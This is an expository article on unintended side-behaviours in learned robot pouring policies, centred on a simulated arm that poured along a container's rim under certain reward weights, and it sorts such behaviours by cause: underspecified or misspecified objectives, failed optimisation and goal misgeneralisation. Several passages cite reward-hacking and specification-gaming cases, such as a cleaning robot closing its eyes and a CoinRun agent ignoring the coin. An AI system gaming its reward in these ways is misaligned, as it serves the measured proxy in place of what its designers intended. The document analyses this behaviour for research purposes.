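# Unintended side-behaviours in learned robot manipulation policies and what they reveal about task specification

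## How a robot arm learns a task and how the task is stated to it

In *Robotic Skill Diversification via Active Mutation of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, van Buuren, Giglio and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pour liquid from a glass into a container. Under some training settings, the arm learned to pour along the container's rim instead. They had not asked for this motion, but thought it might be useful for cleaning rims.

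Robot manipulation is the use of robots to move or change objects by touching them. A factory arm repeats motions that engineers wrote out in advance. With a learned arm, people state what they want, more or less completely, and a training procedure finds the motions. Pouring is an established test of such learning because, as *One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art* (2026) explains, the result depends at once on the shape of the cup, the behaviour of the fluid and how the jug moves and turns. A pour can also be slightly messy, slow or wasteful, unlike a block, which is either on the stack or off it. Van Buuren and colleagues chose pouring because its outcome is so sensitive to how the reward weights these faults.

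### The control loop

A robot arm runs in a loop. Its sensors produce an observation, a learned rule turns the observation into an action, and the motors carry out the action. Roboticists call the rule a *policy*, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Many policies pick their actions partly at random, so a policy is written as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

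*Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation* (van Buuren, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, describes the pouring robot's observations, actions and timing. The observation consists of the arm's joint positions and velocities, the position and orientation of the *end effector* (the hand or tool at the end of the arm, here gripping the glass) and the force on a scale under the container. The robot has no camera and no sensor for liquid on the table. Each action is six numbers, which specify a small shift along each of three axes and a small turn about each. The published article instead gives the actions as joint torques, but the thesis has the more detailed account. The simulator runs at 120 steps a second, and the policy acts every thirtieth step, or four times a second. A pour of five and a half seconds therefore involves about 22 decisions.

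A *rollout* is one complete execution of a policy, and its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of positions, orientations and actions. The same policy can produce quite different trajectories on different attempts, so a single rollout is weak evidence about it. Van Buuren and colleagues ran each of their policies ten times. Some policies do not use a new observation for every action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a design in which the network predicts a "chunk" of several actions and the robot executes the first few before the network receives a new observation.

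### What a normal pour looks like in the data

*Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) describes an ordinary pour as a series of steps. The robot finds the cup's opening with a camera on its wrist, brings the mouth of the bottle above it, tilts the bottle in 5° increments, and, when the pouring is complete, turns the bottle upright and returns it. In the 284 human motions used in *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020), a pour took between 3.2 and 8.7 seconds.

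The Delft logs record four quantities for every rollout: the position of the end effector, its orientation, the torque at the joints and the vertical force on the scale. In the fast pour that van Buuren describes, the glass shifts to the right, then swings back to the left after about three seconds while slowly rising. It also pitches forward by about 20° and turns by about 40° around the vertical axis. The force on the scale stays low for two seconds, jumps briefly as the first liquid lands, fluctuates, and reaches the target weight at about 5.5 seconds.

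A slow pour by another policy from the same study reached the target at about 7.5 seconds and differed from the fast pour almost throughout. Liquid began to arrive within the first second and later came in small gulps. The glass tipped firmly to one side, with angles near 200° where the fast pour had 20° and 40°. Both pours succeeded, so normal trajectories can vary widely, and an unusual shape in the position or orientation trace is poor evidence on its own that anything went wrong.

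Joint torque is the turning force that each motor exerts. The Delft study adds up the absolute values of the torques to measure effort but does not plot the torque. Holding up the arm and the full glass should take fairly steady torque, which would fall slightly as the glass empties and spike wherever the arm speeds up or stops.

Contact force, apparently the most direct of these measurements, is also hard to read accurately. The simulated scale, a pair of stacked plates with a contact sensor between them, gave wrong readings in the first seconds of many rollouts, so van Buuren discarded the early data and waited for the force to settle before treating it as a weight. Other robots measure the load at the wrist holding the bottle, which is harder still. According to *FlowVLA* (2026), a study of pouring a requested quantity, the tilt of the container, the motion of the arm and the sloshing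 of the liquid all disturb the wrist reading. Adding force feedback to a policy raised its success rate after the grasp from 33.3% to 70.4% in one design and 73.8% in another, but the average error in the poured amount was still 50.3 g and 101.6 g, respectively. Force feedback helped the robot stop pouring, but not reliably at the right amount. The error fell to 13.1 g only with a system that keeps a running estimate of flow and mass and uses a separate estimate of completion to end the pour.

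### Learning from reward

A policy can come from trial and error or from examples, and a tutorial by Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, covers both. Trial and error goes by the name of *reinforcement learning*. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

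Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the last step of the attempt, and the expectation averages over randomness in both the policy and the world. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Van Buuren gives 0.99 as the typical value. At four decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about two-thirds of its weight, since $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. The people's wishes affect this sum only through $r$. If two policies have the same expected total, the objective scores them equally, however different they look to a bystander.

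The Delft team maximised the sum with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and making several passes over that batch to adjust the network. A second network estimates how much reward to expect from each state, and an action's *advantage* is the reward it earned minus that estimate. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A big change based on one batch can wreck a policy that was working, so PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any further gain from pushing that ratio outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with random behaviour scored as 0 and the best result as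 1, this clipping gave an average of 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of one task that went very badly. These methods affect how steadily the policy improves at earning reward, not whether the reward is worth maximising.

### Learning from demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. The simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) calls the most widely used approach in robot learning. For each recorded moment, the network receives the robot's observations and predicts an action $\hat a_t$. Training reduces the squared error $(\hat a_t - a_t)^2$ between that prediction and the action $a_t$ the person took. The formula includes no reward or measure of success,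 so the network is trained to copy everything in a demonstration, including mistakes such as a spill.

Squared error can also fail when demonstrators do the task in different ways, because it favours the average of their actions. If half of them carry the jug to the left of a vase and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest average error lies in between, where the vase stands. *Diffusion policies* avoid this by generating actions instead of averaging them. The network starts from random numbers and removes the noise in stages, guided by the observation, until a plausible action remains. Such a policy can go left on one attempt and right on the next. However, Agia points out that its actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next, which makes its behaviour harder to monitor.

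A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) extends imitation to many tasks. *HyperVLA* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and predicts the robot's action. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it by behaviour cloning on a large collection of demonstrations. Google's RT-2, an early example from 2023, produced actions as text tokens, in the same form as words. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ followed in 2024.

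By 2025 and 2026, many groups were using both routes in sequence. They first trained the robot on demonstrations so that it could roughly do the task, then used reinforcement learning to improve on what the demonstrators showed. *ExToken* (2026) traces how researchers applied PPO and algorithms from language-model training to VLAs. The methods differ in what they leave fixed. *TEMPO* (2026) freezes the vision-and-language core of the model and uses feedback on live attempts to improve the part that produces movements. DSRL, which *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) uses for comparison, learns which noise to feed into a pretrained policy and is rewarded only for success at the end of an attempt. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains a VLA on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A separate network estimates how well the task is going, and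 the policy receives an extra input, a yes-or-no label for whether an action was better than expected.

A robot trained in this way has learned its task from two places, and they need not agree.

### The ways of stating a task, and what each leaves out

The *intended task* is what the people who set the task want done, including conditions they never wrote down. The *task specification* is everything they use to convey that task to the learner: the reward, the demonstrations, the instruction and the test for success. It also includes the choice of sensors, because a reward or test can depend only on what is measured.

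A person told to "pour water into the cup" infers requirements that the instruction leaves out. The water should not spill on the table, the jug should not knock the cup over, and the pour should take seconds rather than minutes. If there are two cups, the right one is probably the one somebody is holding out.

A hand-written reward covers only the conditions for which it has a term. *SkillWeaver* (2026), a system for generating robot training data, has one reward for placing an object and another for placing it upright. The first does not penalise an object for lying on its side. The second adds a term that is positive whenever the object's tilt falls below the smallest tilt so far. This term requires the object to stand but constrains only the direction of its vertical axis, so a mug's handle may still point anywhere. The reward in van Buuren and colleagues' pouring study has a similar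 gap. They define success as pouring quickly, without spilling and with little energy, but their reward adds up liquid on the scale, elapsed time and effort, with no separate term for spills.

Demonstrations convey many details that are tedious to put into a formula, such as a sensible height and speed, but they do not mark which features matter. If the cup in every recording is blue and stands on the left, the data fit "the blue cup" and "the left cup" equally well. The recordings also do not show whether a four-second pour was a requirement or just the demonstrator's pace. Even the intended amount can be unclear, because people miss their own targets. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* avoids this last problem by labelling each human pour with the volume that actually came out, so nobody has to know the person's target.

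The written instruction can specify the blue cup and a quantity, but it rarely mentions contact or spillage because speakers take their expectations about these for granted. A VLA has to get those expectations from its training data. Agia notes that such models remain highly sensitive to how an instruction is phrased. Two instructions that mean the same to a person may therefore lead to different movements.

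Of all the ways to state a task, a success test tends to give the least detail. In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025), the goal is a fill level, given as a percentage of the container's maximum, within a tolerance of $\pm c$. The planner receives a reward only at the end of a plan. The reward is $1 + 1/(k+1)$ if the predicted level does not exceed the upper limit and zero otherwise, where $k$ is the number of pouring actions, so shorter plans score higher. The state includes only the level in the receiving container, so a plan that also wets the table scores the same as a clean one of the same length that ends at the same level. Other tests measure more than the fill level. In a master's thesis that reviews 39 articles on robot pouring, Goeksu sorts the performance measures into the amount poured, the spillage and the distance between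 trajectories, and a robot can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

A robot's sensors limit how its task can be stated. The Delft robot has no direct measure of liquid spilled on the table, although a spill leaves the scale reading lower than it could have been. If the glass presses down on the container, the reading rises even though no liquid has been added. The force on the scale is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted, which here is liquid in the container. Engineers can hardly avoid using proxies. Van Buuren chose the scale because it gives continuous feedback without the need to track the volume of liquid, and in most pours force and volume do rise together.

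When the specification differs from the intended task, a robot can develop a *side-behaviour*, a learned pattern of action that the people who set the task did not intend, whether or not the task also gets done. A single slip does not count. Identifying a side-behaviour requires knowing what people intended, which is not always clear from the data. In 9 of 33 completed trials in *FlowVLA*, the robot began to return from the pouring position and then poured again, and in 4 of those it reversed more than once. This could be a side-behaviour in a task that succeeded, or the robot could be topping up as a person would when filling a glass. Pouring along a rim is easier to classify as unintended, but classifying it does not identify its cause. The task may have been underspecified (several behaviours satisfied the specification equally well) or misspecified (the specification ranked the unwanted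 behaviour above the intended one), or the specification may have been sound and the training poor.

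## The pouring experiment in which a robot poured along the rim

Van Buuren and colleagues trained the same simulated arm on the same pour under 25 versions of a reward function to see which other behaviours would turn up. Engineers normally tune one reward function until the robot does its task well. Van Buuren and colleagues call each change to the reward a "mutation", by analogy with evolution, and argue that a policy that pours badly may still be a useful starting point for another task. Peternel, who supervised the thesis, had earlier co-written *Robotic Skill Mutation in Robot-to-Robot Propagation During a Physically Collaborative Sawing Task* (Maessen, Prendergast and Peternel, 2023), which studied how a sawing skill changed as it passed between robots. The physical environment produced those changes, whereas the experimenters in the pouring study made theirs deliberately, and only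 in the reward.

The arm is a Franka Emika Panda. The liquid in its glass is modelled as particles that collide with one another and with the glass. Van Buuren set the particles' cohesion, viscosity and surface tension to imitate water.

### The reward formula

The robot's reward is

$$R(s,a) = e^{-t/w_t}\cdot w_a A - w_e E$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $E$ is effort and $t$ is the time since the attempt began, while $w_a$, $w_e$ and $w_t$ are weights that the experimenters choose. Effort is the summed absolute joint torque described earlier, and accuracy is the amount of liquid in the container, inferred from the extra force on the scale. The name "accuracy" is a little misleading, because $A$ rises with every gram and the formula has no penalty for passing the target. The formula also has no spill term, so when liquid spills, the robot loses only the reward that liquid would have earned. Van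 Buuren proposes that future work add either a spill penalty or a measure of how far from the container's centre the robot pours.

The formula follows a model of human movement in which a movement is worth less the longer it takes and the more effort it requires. It therefore multiplies the reward for liquid by a factor that shrinks with time, and subtracts effort separately.

A larger time weight $w_t$ makes the time penalty milder, because $t$ is divided by $w_t$. The table gives the time factor $e^{-t/w_t}$ for the fast and slow pours described earlier.

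| $w_t$ | Factor at 5.5 s | Factor at 7.5 s | Slow pour's factor as a share of the fast pour's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0006 | 14% |
| 13 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 86% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 37 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 49 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 96% |

At $w_t = 1$, the reward for liquid on the scale after 5.5 seconds is 0.4% of what it would have been at the start. At 13 it is about two-thirds, and at 25, 37 and 49 it is 80%, 86% and 89%. Although the five weights are evenly spaced, the lowest makes speed nearly all that matters, while the effects of the other four differ only moderately. PPO's discount also favours early reward. With the typical value of 0.99 and 22 decisions in 5.5 seconds, it comes to $0.99^{22} \approx 0.80$, about the same as the time factor at $w_t = 25$.

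The time factor shrinks the reward for liquid but not the effort penalty. At $w_t = 1$, a robot that takes 5.5 seconds therefore receives the full effort penalty and almost no reward for the liquid. It would need nearly 200 times as much liquid to offset a given effort as it would at $w_t = 25$. Pouring earlier helps considerably, since the factor for $w_t = 1$ is 0.05 at three seconds, twelve times its value at 5.5 seconds, and some of the fast policies finished in under three seconds. If the effort weight is zero, even a tiny reward for liquid is worth having. A small reward also need not stop the robot from learning, because the PPO procedure in the thesis rescales the advantages before it updates the policy.

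Van Buuren kept $w_a$ fixed throughout. In early tests, varying it disrupted training more than varying the other weights did, because the robot lost its reliable signal for reaching the goal.

### Twenty-five settings and their outcomes

The team started from a baseline that poured well, with a time weight $w_t$ of 25 and an effort weight of 0.30. For each weight, they picked two fixed values below the baseline and two above it, although in principle a mutation adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The effort weights were 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, which combined with the five time weights to give 25 settings.

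Training depends partly on chance, so the team trained three policies at each setting, 75 in all. They ran each policy ten times, for a total of 750 simulations, and then classified the policies by hand. They excluded any simulation in which the robot was still pouring when time ran out, so the slowest pours are the most likely to be missing. They do not report how many simulations they excluded, and the number they analysed may be lower than 750.

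The label "no policy" changed meaning between the thesis and the article. In the thesis, van Buuren used it where he saw no effective learning. In the article, van Buuren and colleagues used it for a policy that they could not link to any immediately identifiable task. Under the second definition, a steady, repeatable movement with no obvious use would be labelled "no policy", so the number of new behaviours depends partly on what uses the labellers could think of.

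Both texts report that sixteen settings produced successful pouring, four produced something else that looked useful, and five produced nothing usable. The authors call these "policies", but the totals add up to 25, so they must refer to settings. Neither text breaks down the 75 policies or the 750 rollouts by setting, so the success rate at any one setting is unknown.

Counting the labels in the results grid gives slightly different totals. The table groups the labels by effort weight, with five settings in each row. A setting counts as pouring if its label includes the word "pouring".

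| Effort weight | Pouring | Only another behaviour | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 (watering) | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 (shaking) | 1 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 (shaking) | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 (rim pouring) | 3 |
| All | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The labels thus give 15, 5 and 5, while the text gives 16, 4 and 5. The grid also colours each setting by outcome: blue if the robot reached the goal, green if it showed a new skill but missed the goal, and red if it learned nothing viable. These colours record success separately from the type of movement. The counts may differ because the authors counted one of the "shaker" settings as a success, since a shaking robot can fill the container, as the one described in both texts did. The labels do not show which setting this would be.

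The totals also understate how common the unintended behaviours were. Six of the 15 pouring settings have a second label, five for shaking and one for rim pouring. Altogether, 11 of the 25 settings have a label for something the team had not asked for: eight for shaking, two for rim pouring and one for watering. Van Buuren says he gave a setting several labels when its three training runs produced different behaviours. The same reward, arm and algorithm therefore apparently produced an ordinary pour in one run and a rim pour in another at the setting marked "pouring, fast" and "rim cleaner".

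Failures were most frequent at the highest effort weight, where the robot poured in only one of five settings. Van Buuren thinks a high effort penalty discourages the energetic movements through which a robot would discover how to pour. He also blames heavy time penalties, but this is hard to check because he associates low time weights with fast pours and higher ones with failures, although in his formula a higher weight means a lighter penalty. Settings close to the baseline could also fail. With $w_t$ still at 25 and the effort weight lowered from 0.30 to 0.15, training failed consistently, while the robot poured in the other three settings next to the baseline.

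### The movements and the force on the scale

Van Buuren attributes the brief force peak at the start of the fast pour to the inertia of the liquid. The peak is harmless, but it shows that the scale responds to more than the weight of the container's contents.

The robot that poured along the rim began much like the slow pourer, moving the glass away from its base and then gradually bringing it back. Between the first and sixth seconds, it moved the glass left and then corrected to the right, at a nearly constant height. The glass's orientation was almost the same as in the slow pour, with one angle near 200°, one near zero and one near −200°, but the position trace was unsteady throughout the pour, which van Buuren attributes to physical contact with the rim. The force on the scale was also erratic, peaking at around five seconds and then settling slightly above the target. This was one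 of the better rollouts, since in others the robot poured partly or entirely on the outer edge.

Shaking looks like a slow pour with a vibration added. The glass drifts to the right, dips during the first second and then rises, while its position and orientation oscillate slightly. The liquid arrives in bursts, so the force rises in steps. In the rollout that both texts describe, the robot reached the target and spilled only a little, but over repeated trials this behaviour was more likely to overshoot or spill.

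Van Buuren had included the effort term partly to prevent jittery movement, such as rapid oscillation that speeds up the pour by exploiting the simulator. Shaking nevertheless appeared at four of the five effort weights, including the two highest. This may be because the penalty sums the absolute values of the torques. A joint that holds up the arm exerts a steady torque, and a small shake raises and lowers that torque by about the same amount. As long as the torque never changes direction, these changes cancel in the sum, so shaking adds almost nothing to the penalty. It adds more mainly at joints that would otherwise exert little torque. A term that penalised *changes* in torque would target jitter more directly.

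Watering strayed furthest from the task. The robot started pouring outside the container and kept moving right, away from it, until the arm reached a mechanical limit, by which time the glass was empty. One angle rose to about 20° and fell to about −20° while another did the reverse, which twisted the glass. The force on the scale dipped below zero just after two seconds and spiked at 2.5 seconds. According to van Buuren, the container had briefly lifted off the sensor and then slammed back down under the impact of the liquid. The reading settled at around 1 N, roughly the weight of 100 g of water, which was too little. None of the watering rollouts reached the target. This behaviour appeared at an effort weight of zero, so a wide sweep of the arm was not penalised.

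### Two accounts of the rim pour

Van Buuren's thesis, defended in July 2025, and the September 2025 article describe the path of the rim pour in nearly the same words, including the correction between the first and sixth seconds. They evidently refer to the same rollout, but they give different impressions of what happened in it.

In the thesis, van Buuren says the robot touched the container, tracing its rim during the pour, and attributes the erratic force to intermittent contact that moved the container. In the article, van Buuren and colleagues describe liquid landing on the edge and do not mention contact. They interpret the force record as a sign that the container was partly full, because some of the liquid went in and some went outside. The article also omits the thesis's remark that the reading ended slightly above the target.

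The two accounts are compatible, since a robot can knock the rim and pour over it at the same time, and a glass that holds more than the target amount can still fill the container sufficiently if some liquid is lost. But they imply different faults. If the liquid only landed in the wrong place, the robot aimed badly under a reward that did not penalize spilling. If the glass also pressed on the container, some of what was measured as liquid may have been pressure from the glass.

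Van Buuren discusses how often the behaviour recurred only in the thesis. He was surprised that it emerged repeatedly in different training runs, and concludes that it was a "viable behavioral attractor", a solution that training tends to settle into under certain rewards, rather than a random artefact. The grid gives this limited support. Rim pouring appears at two settings, once alone with an effort weight of 0.60 and once alongside fast pouring with an effort weight of 0.45. These settings are at opposite ends of the range of time weights. If each policy received one label, between two and five of the 75 policies poured along the rim. That is more than one isolated case, but too few to establish which rewards favour the behaviour.

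The labels are another source of uncertainty. Van Buuren acknowledges that classifying by eye is open to bias, and "rim cleaner" could describe both a robot that scrapes the edge and one that only pours over it. Van Buuren and colleagues suggest automating the labelling with models that interpret images and language.

### Whether contact with the rim earned reward

The container stands on the upper plate of the scale, and a sensor in the lower plate measures the vertical force that reaches it. Van Buuren used the net contact force. The simulator's documentation, in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_data*, defines this as the sum of the normal contact forces on the sensor's body, which are the forces perpendicular to the touching surfaces. The definition does not distinguish between forces from liquid and forces from a glass.

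Van Buuren set a filter so that the sensor would register only the upper plate, but he read the net force, which Isaac Lab defines separately from the filtered force. Reading the filtered force would not have solved this problem, because when a glass pushes down on the container, that force passes through the upper plate just as the liquid's weight does. Liquid that runs down the outside of the container and collects on the plate would probably register as well.

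The negative dip in the watering record shows that the reading changed for a reason other than the liquid inside. The rim-pouring policy may have benefited from such false readings, although neither text proposes or tests this hypothesis. It is plausible because a downward push of 0.5 N, which is light for a robot arm, would register as about 50 g of liquid, about half the reading of roughly 1 N for the whole watering pour.

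Contact could also have reduced effort. A glass resting on the rim is partly supported by the container, so the joints need less torque to hold it up. Leaning on the rim could therefore raise $A$ and lower $E$ together. If this mattered, rim pouring should be more common where effort is weighted heavily. Both settings that produced it have one of the two highest effort weights, but this is weak evidence, because two settings picked at random from the 25 would both have one of those weights 15% of the time.

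There are also reasons to doubt that the robot learned to inflate the reading by leaning the glass on the container. The contact was intermittent and erratic, which looks more like accidental bumping than learned leaning. The behaviour also did not reach the target reliably, as a dependable way of inflating the reading should have done. A simpler explanation is that the robot had learned a low, slow pour slightly off centre, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from touching the container.

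How contact with the container affected the reward depends largely on when the robot was rewarded for liquid, and the thesis is unclear about this. In the appendix on the simulator, van Buuren describes a filter that waits for the force to settle, treats this as the end of the pour and uses the settled reading for the reward. Contact would then earn reward only if the glass was still leaning on the container when the reading settled, so a brief knock would earn nothing. In the appendix on the learning problem, the robot receives a reward at every time step, proportional to the "additional" force on the container. If "additional" means above the weight of the empty container, the robot earns reward for as long as it presses on the container. If it means an increase since the previous step, a knock earns reward at first, but the robot loses it when the force falls again, unless the program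 ignores decreases.

The thesis does not include the reward code, which would settle the question. Its appendices contain the sensor configuration and pseudocode for PPO, but not the conditions that end a rollout or any learning curves. The conditions would show whether a brief push past the target could count as success, and the curves would show whether reward rose when the robot began to touch the rim.

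The team could have tested this hypothesis directly in the simulation. Van Buuren's fluid program can report the position of every particle, so they could have counted the particles inside the container and compared their weight with the reading on the scale. The hypothesis would be supported if the reading exceeded that weight while the glass touched the rim and the policy earned more reward as a result. It would fail if the reading matched the weight whenever the robot received reward. *DexMV* (2021) includes such a count in the reward for another simulated pouring task. The main reward depends on the final number of particles in the container, and smaller terms reward the robot for bringing its hand to the mug and the mug to the container. Pressing on the rim adds no particles, so it would earn nothing from the main term.

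A physical robot cannot count the particles of liquid it pours, which is a good reason to train with a scale. But any fault in the scale reading could then carry over to a real kitchen or laboratory, though perhaps not in the same form. Van Buuren cautions that his simulated liquid does not behave exactly like a real one, and the team did not test any of the policies on a physical arm. A real glass dragged along the rim might slip, chip or tip the container over, and each of these would change what the robot gained from the contact.

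## Causes of a side-behaviour and the tests that tell them apart

A robot that pours along a rim may have earned more reward that way, or it may have learned to pour badly. The two cases can look identical on video. Telling them apart requires knowing how much reward the intended pour would have earned, which the motion doesn't show.

### Five causes

Let $J$ be the expected total reward defined earlier, $\pi_I$ a policy that does the intended task and $\pi_D$ the policy with the side-behaviour.

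An objective is *underspecified* if the two policies tie, $J(\pi_D) = J(\pi_I)$. For example, if a reward counts only the liquid in the container, a pour from the left earns as much as a pour from the right, and chance or a quirk of the learning algorithm determines which one the robot learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in networks that make predictions, for instance from medical images, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data, but that may behave very differently on other data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

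An objective is *misspecified* if the side-behaviour scores higher on it than the intended behaviour, so that $J(\pi_D) > J(\pi_I)$. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a wrong objective as one that leads to harm when maximised, even with perfect learning and infinite data. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. The paper calls this reward hacking and traces it to several sources, including imperfect sensors and proxies that track success under ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a learner pushes hard on them. Bleach consumption might track how much a robot cleans until the robot earns reward for it and pours bleach down the drain. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes such behaviour to the way people stated the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm,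 and adds mistaken assumptions about the simulator as another source. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

In *failed optimisation*, the intended behaviour would have earned more reward than the learned one, even in the training scenes, but training did not find it. PPO updates the policy in small steps based on what the robot has already tried, so it can settle on a mediocre behaviour if every small change lowers the reward. For example, a robot that pours from too low may need to lift the glass over the rim to do better, but its first attempts at lifting may spill more.

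*Goal misgeneralisation* appears only when the scene changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned points only for reaching a coin, which was worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level the agent could earn it equally well by learning to go right or by learning to get the coin.

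Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this. The training scenes must be varied enough to teach skills that survive a change of scene, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one in training but differ from it later. These conditions are not sufficient, because the result also depends on the algorithm's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendency to find some solutions before others. They expect the wrong goal to be easier to learn, perhaps because it relies on simpler features or because the agent reaches it more often. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. After training where keys were scarce, the agent was placed where they were plentiful, and it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

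An agent can also simply lose its skill in a new scene. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included the reward it had just received.

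Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralisation to underspecified feedback, which seems to merge two separate causes. CoinRun's reward function contains no tie, since running past the coin earns zero. The tie existed only in the training levels. Similarly, if a robot's reward counts liquid in a container that never moves during training, the robot may learn to pour at a certain spot. Pouring there earns nothing once someone moves the container, so this is goal misgeneralisation. Pouring from the left and pouring from the right, however, earn the same reward wherever the container is, so the reward itself underspecifies that choice. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, and by that broad definition CoinRun's task was underspecified too.

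The remaining cause is a *plain error of perception or control*. A camera may place the rim two centimetres from where it is, or the arm may lag behind its commands. With accurate sensors and motors, the same policy would have poured properly. These errors often vary from one pour to the next, but a badly calibrated camera shifts every pour in the same direction, which looks just like a learned habit.

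Causes can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people may state a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalise badly. Repair still depends on which causes are present. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model would probably make the agent less clumsy in new settings, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement would also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

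The same repair can sometimes reduce both capability failures and goal failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that generate intermediate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the split between capability and goals as a sensible description of behaviour, but argues that better estimates reduce both kinds of failure. Judging whether a target is reachable takes skill, and an agent that judges well is less likely to pursue a bad target.

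### Side effects are something else

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the surroundings that the task did not need. A side-behaviour is a pattern of action, and either can occur without the other. For example, a robot could pour along a rim without spilling, and a robot that pours in the ordinary way could still leave a wet ring on the table.

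Amodei and colleagues class side effects as a problem of wrong objectives, because a reward that covers only one aspect of a room implicitly gives no weight to the rest. In the terms used above, that omission alone creates a tie: a robot that passes a vase on the left gets as much reward as one that smashes it, if both take the same time. But if the reward favours speed and going through the vase saves even half a second, the tie becomes a misspecification. A clumsy arm can break the vase under any reward, so the breakage alone does not identify the cause.

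Penalising side effects in general is also difficult. A penalty on the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the current and starting states would penalise the pour itself and give the robot a reason to resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues consider comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but they note that stopping can be harmful when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Stopping can also be harmful when a robot is holding a tilted glass.

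### From a deviation to a flaw in the specification

People who see a robot do something odd often conclude that someone specified the task badly.

1. The policy optimises the stated objective well.
2. The deviant behaviour scores at least as high on that objective as the intended one.
3. No other cause explains the deviation.
4. So the specification does not single out the intended task.

Premise 2 is enough for the conclusion by itself. If a rim pour scores as high as a proper pour, the reward fails to single out the proper pour, whether or not any robot has poured along a rim. Premise 1 matters because people rarely have the scores. If they could be sure that the policy was the best possible one for its reward, they could infer premise 2 without measuring anything, since no other pour could score higher. Premise 3 matters for explaining the behaviour, because a reward can have a flaw that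 didn't affect what the robot did, and fixing that flaw won't change the behaviour.

Premise 1 is often false. Five of the 25 settings in the Delft study produced no usable policy. PPO also maximises something slightly different from the reward, because the training objective van Buuren describes includes a bonus for randomness, to encourage exploration. Even flawless training could therefore produce a policy slightly different from the best one for the stated reward.

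One way to test premise 1 is to strengthen the learner, with more training time or a better algorithm. A robot that was merely stuck should then improve, whereas a side-behaviour caused by the reward should persist or get worse. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would never discover. Another way is to start training from a policy that already pours properly. If the policy drifts towards the rim and earns more reward as it does so, that is strong evidence that the reward is at fault. If it keeps pouring properly, that is weaker evidence in the reward's favour, since the policy may just be stuck at a better solution.

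Testing premise 2 requires comparing the rim pour's score with that of a well-executed intended pour. If the experimenters script the intended pour by hand and it is slow and jerky, the rim pour may score higher for reasons unrelated to the rim. A single policy that does the intended task and reliably outscores the rim pour is enough to show that the reward does not favour the rim pour. Showing that the reward does favour it requires searching for the best intended pour and finding that it still scores lower.

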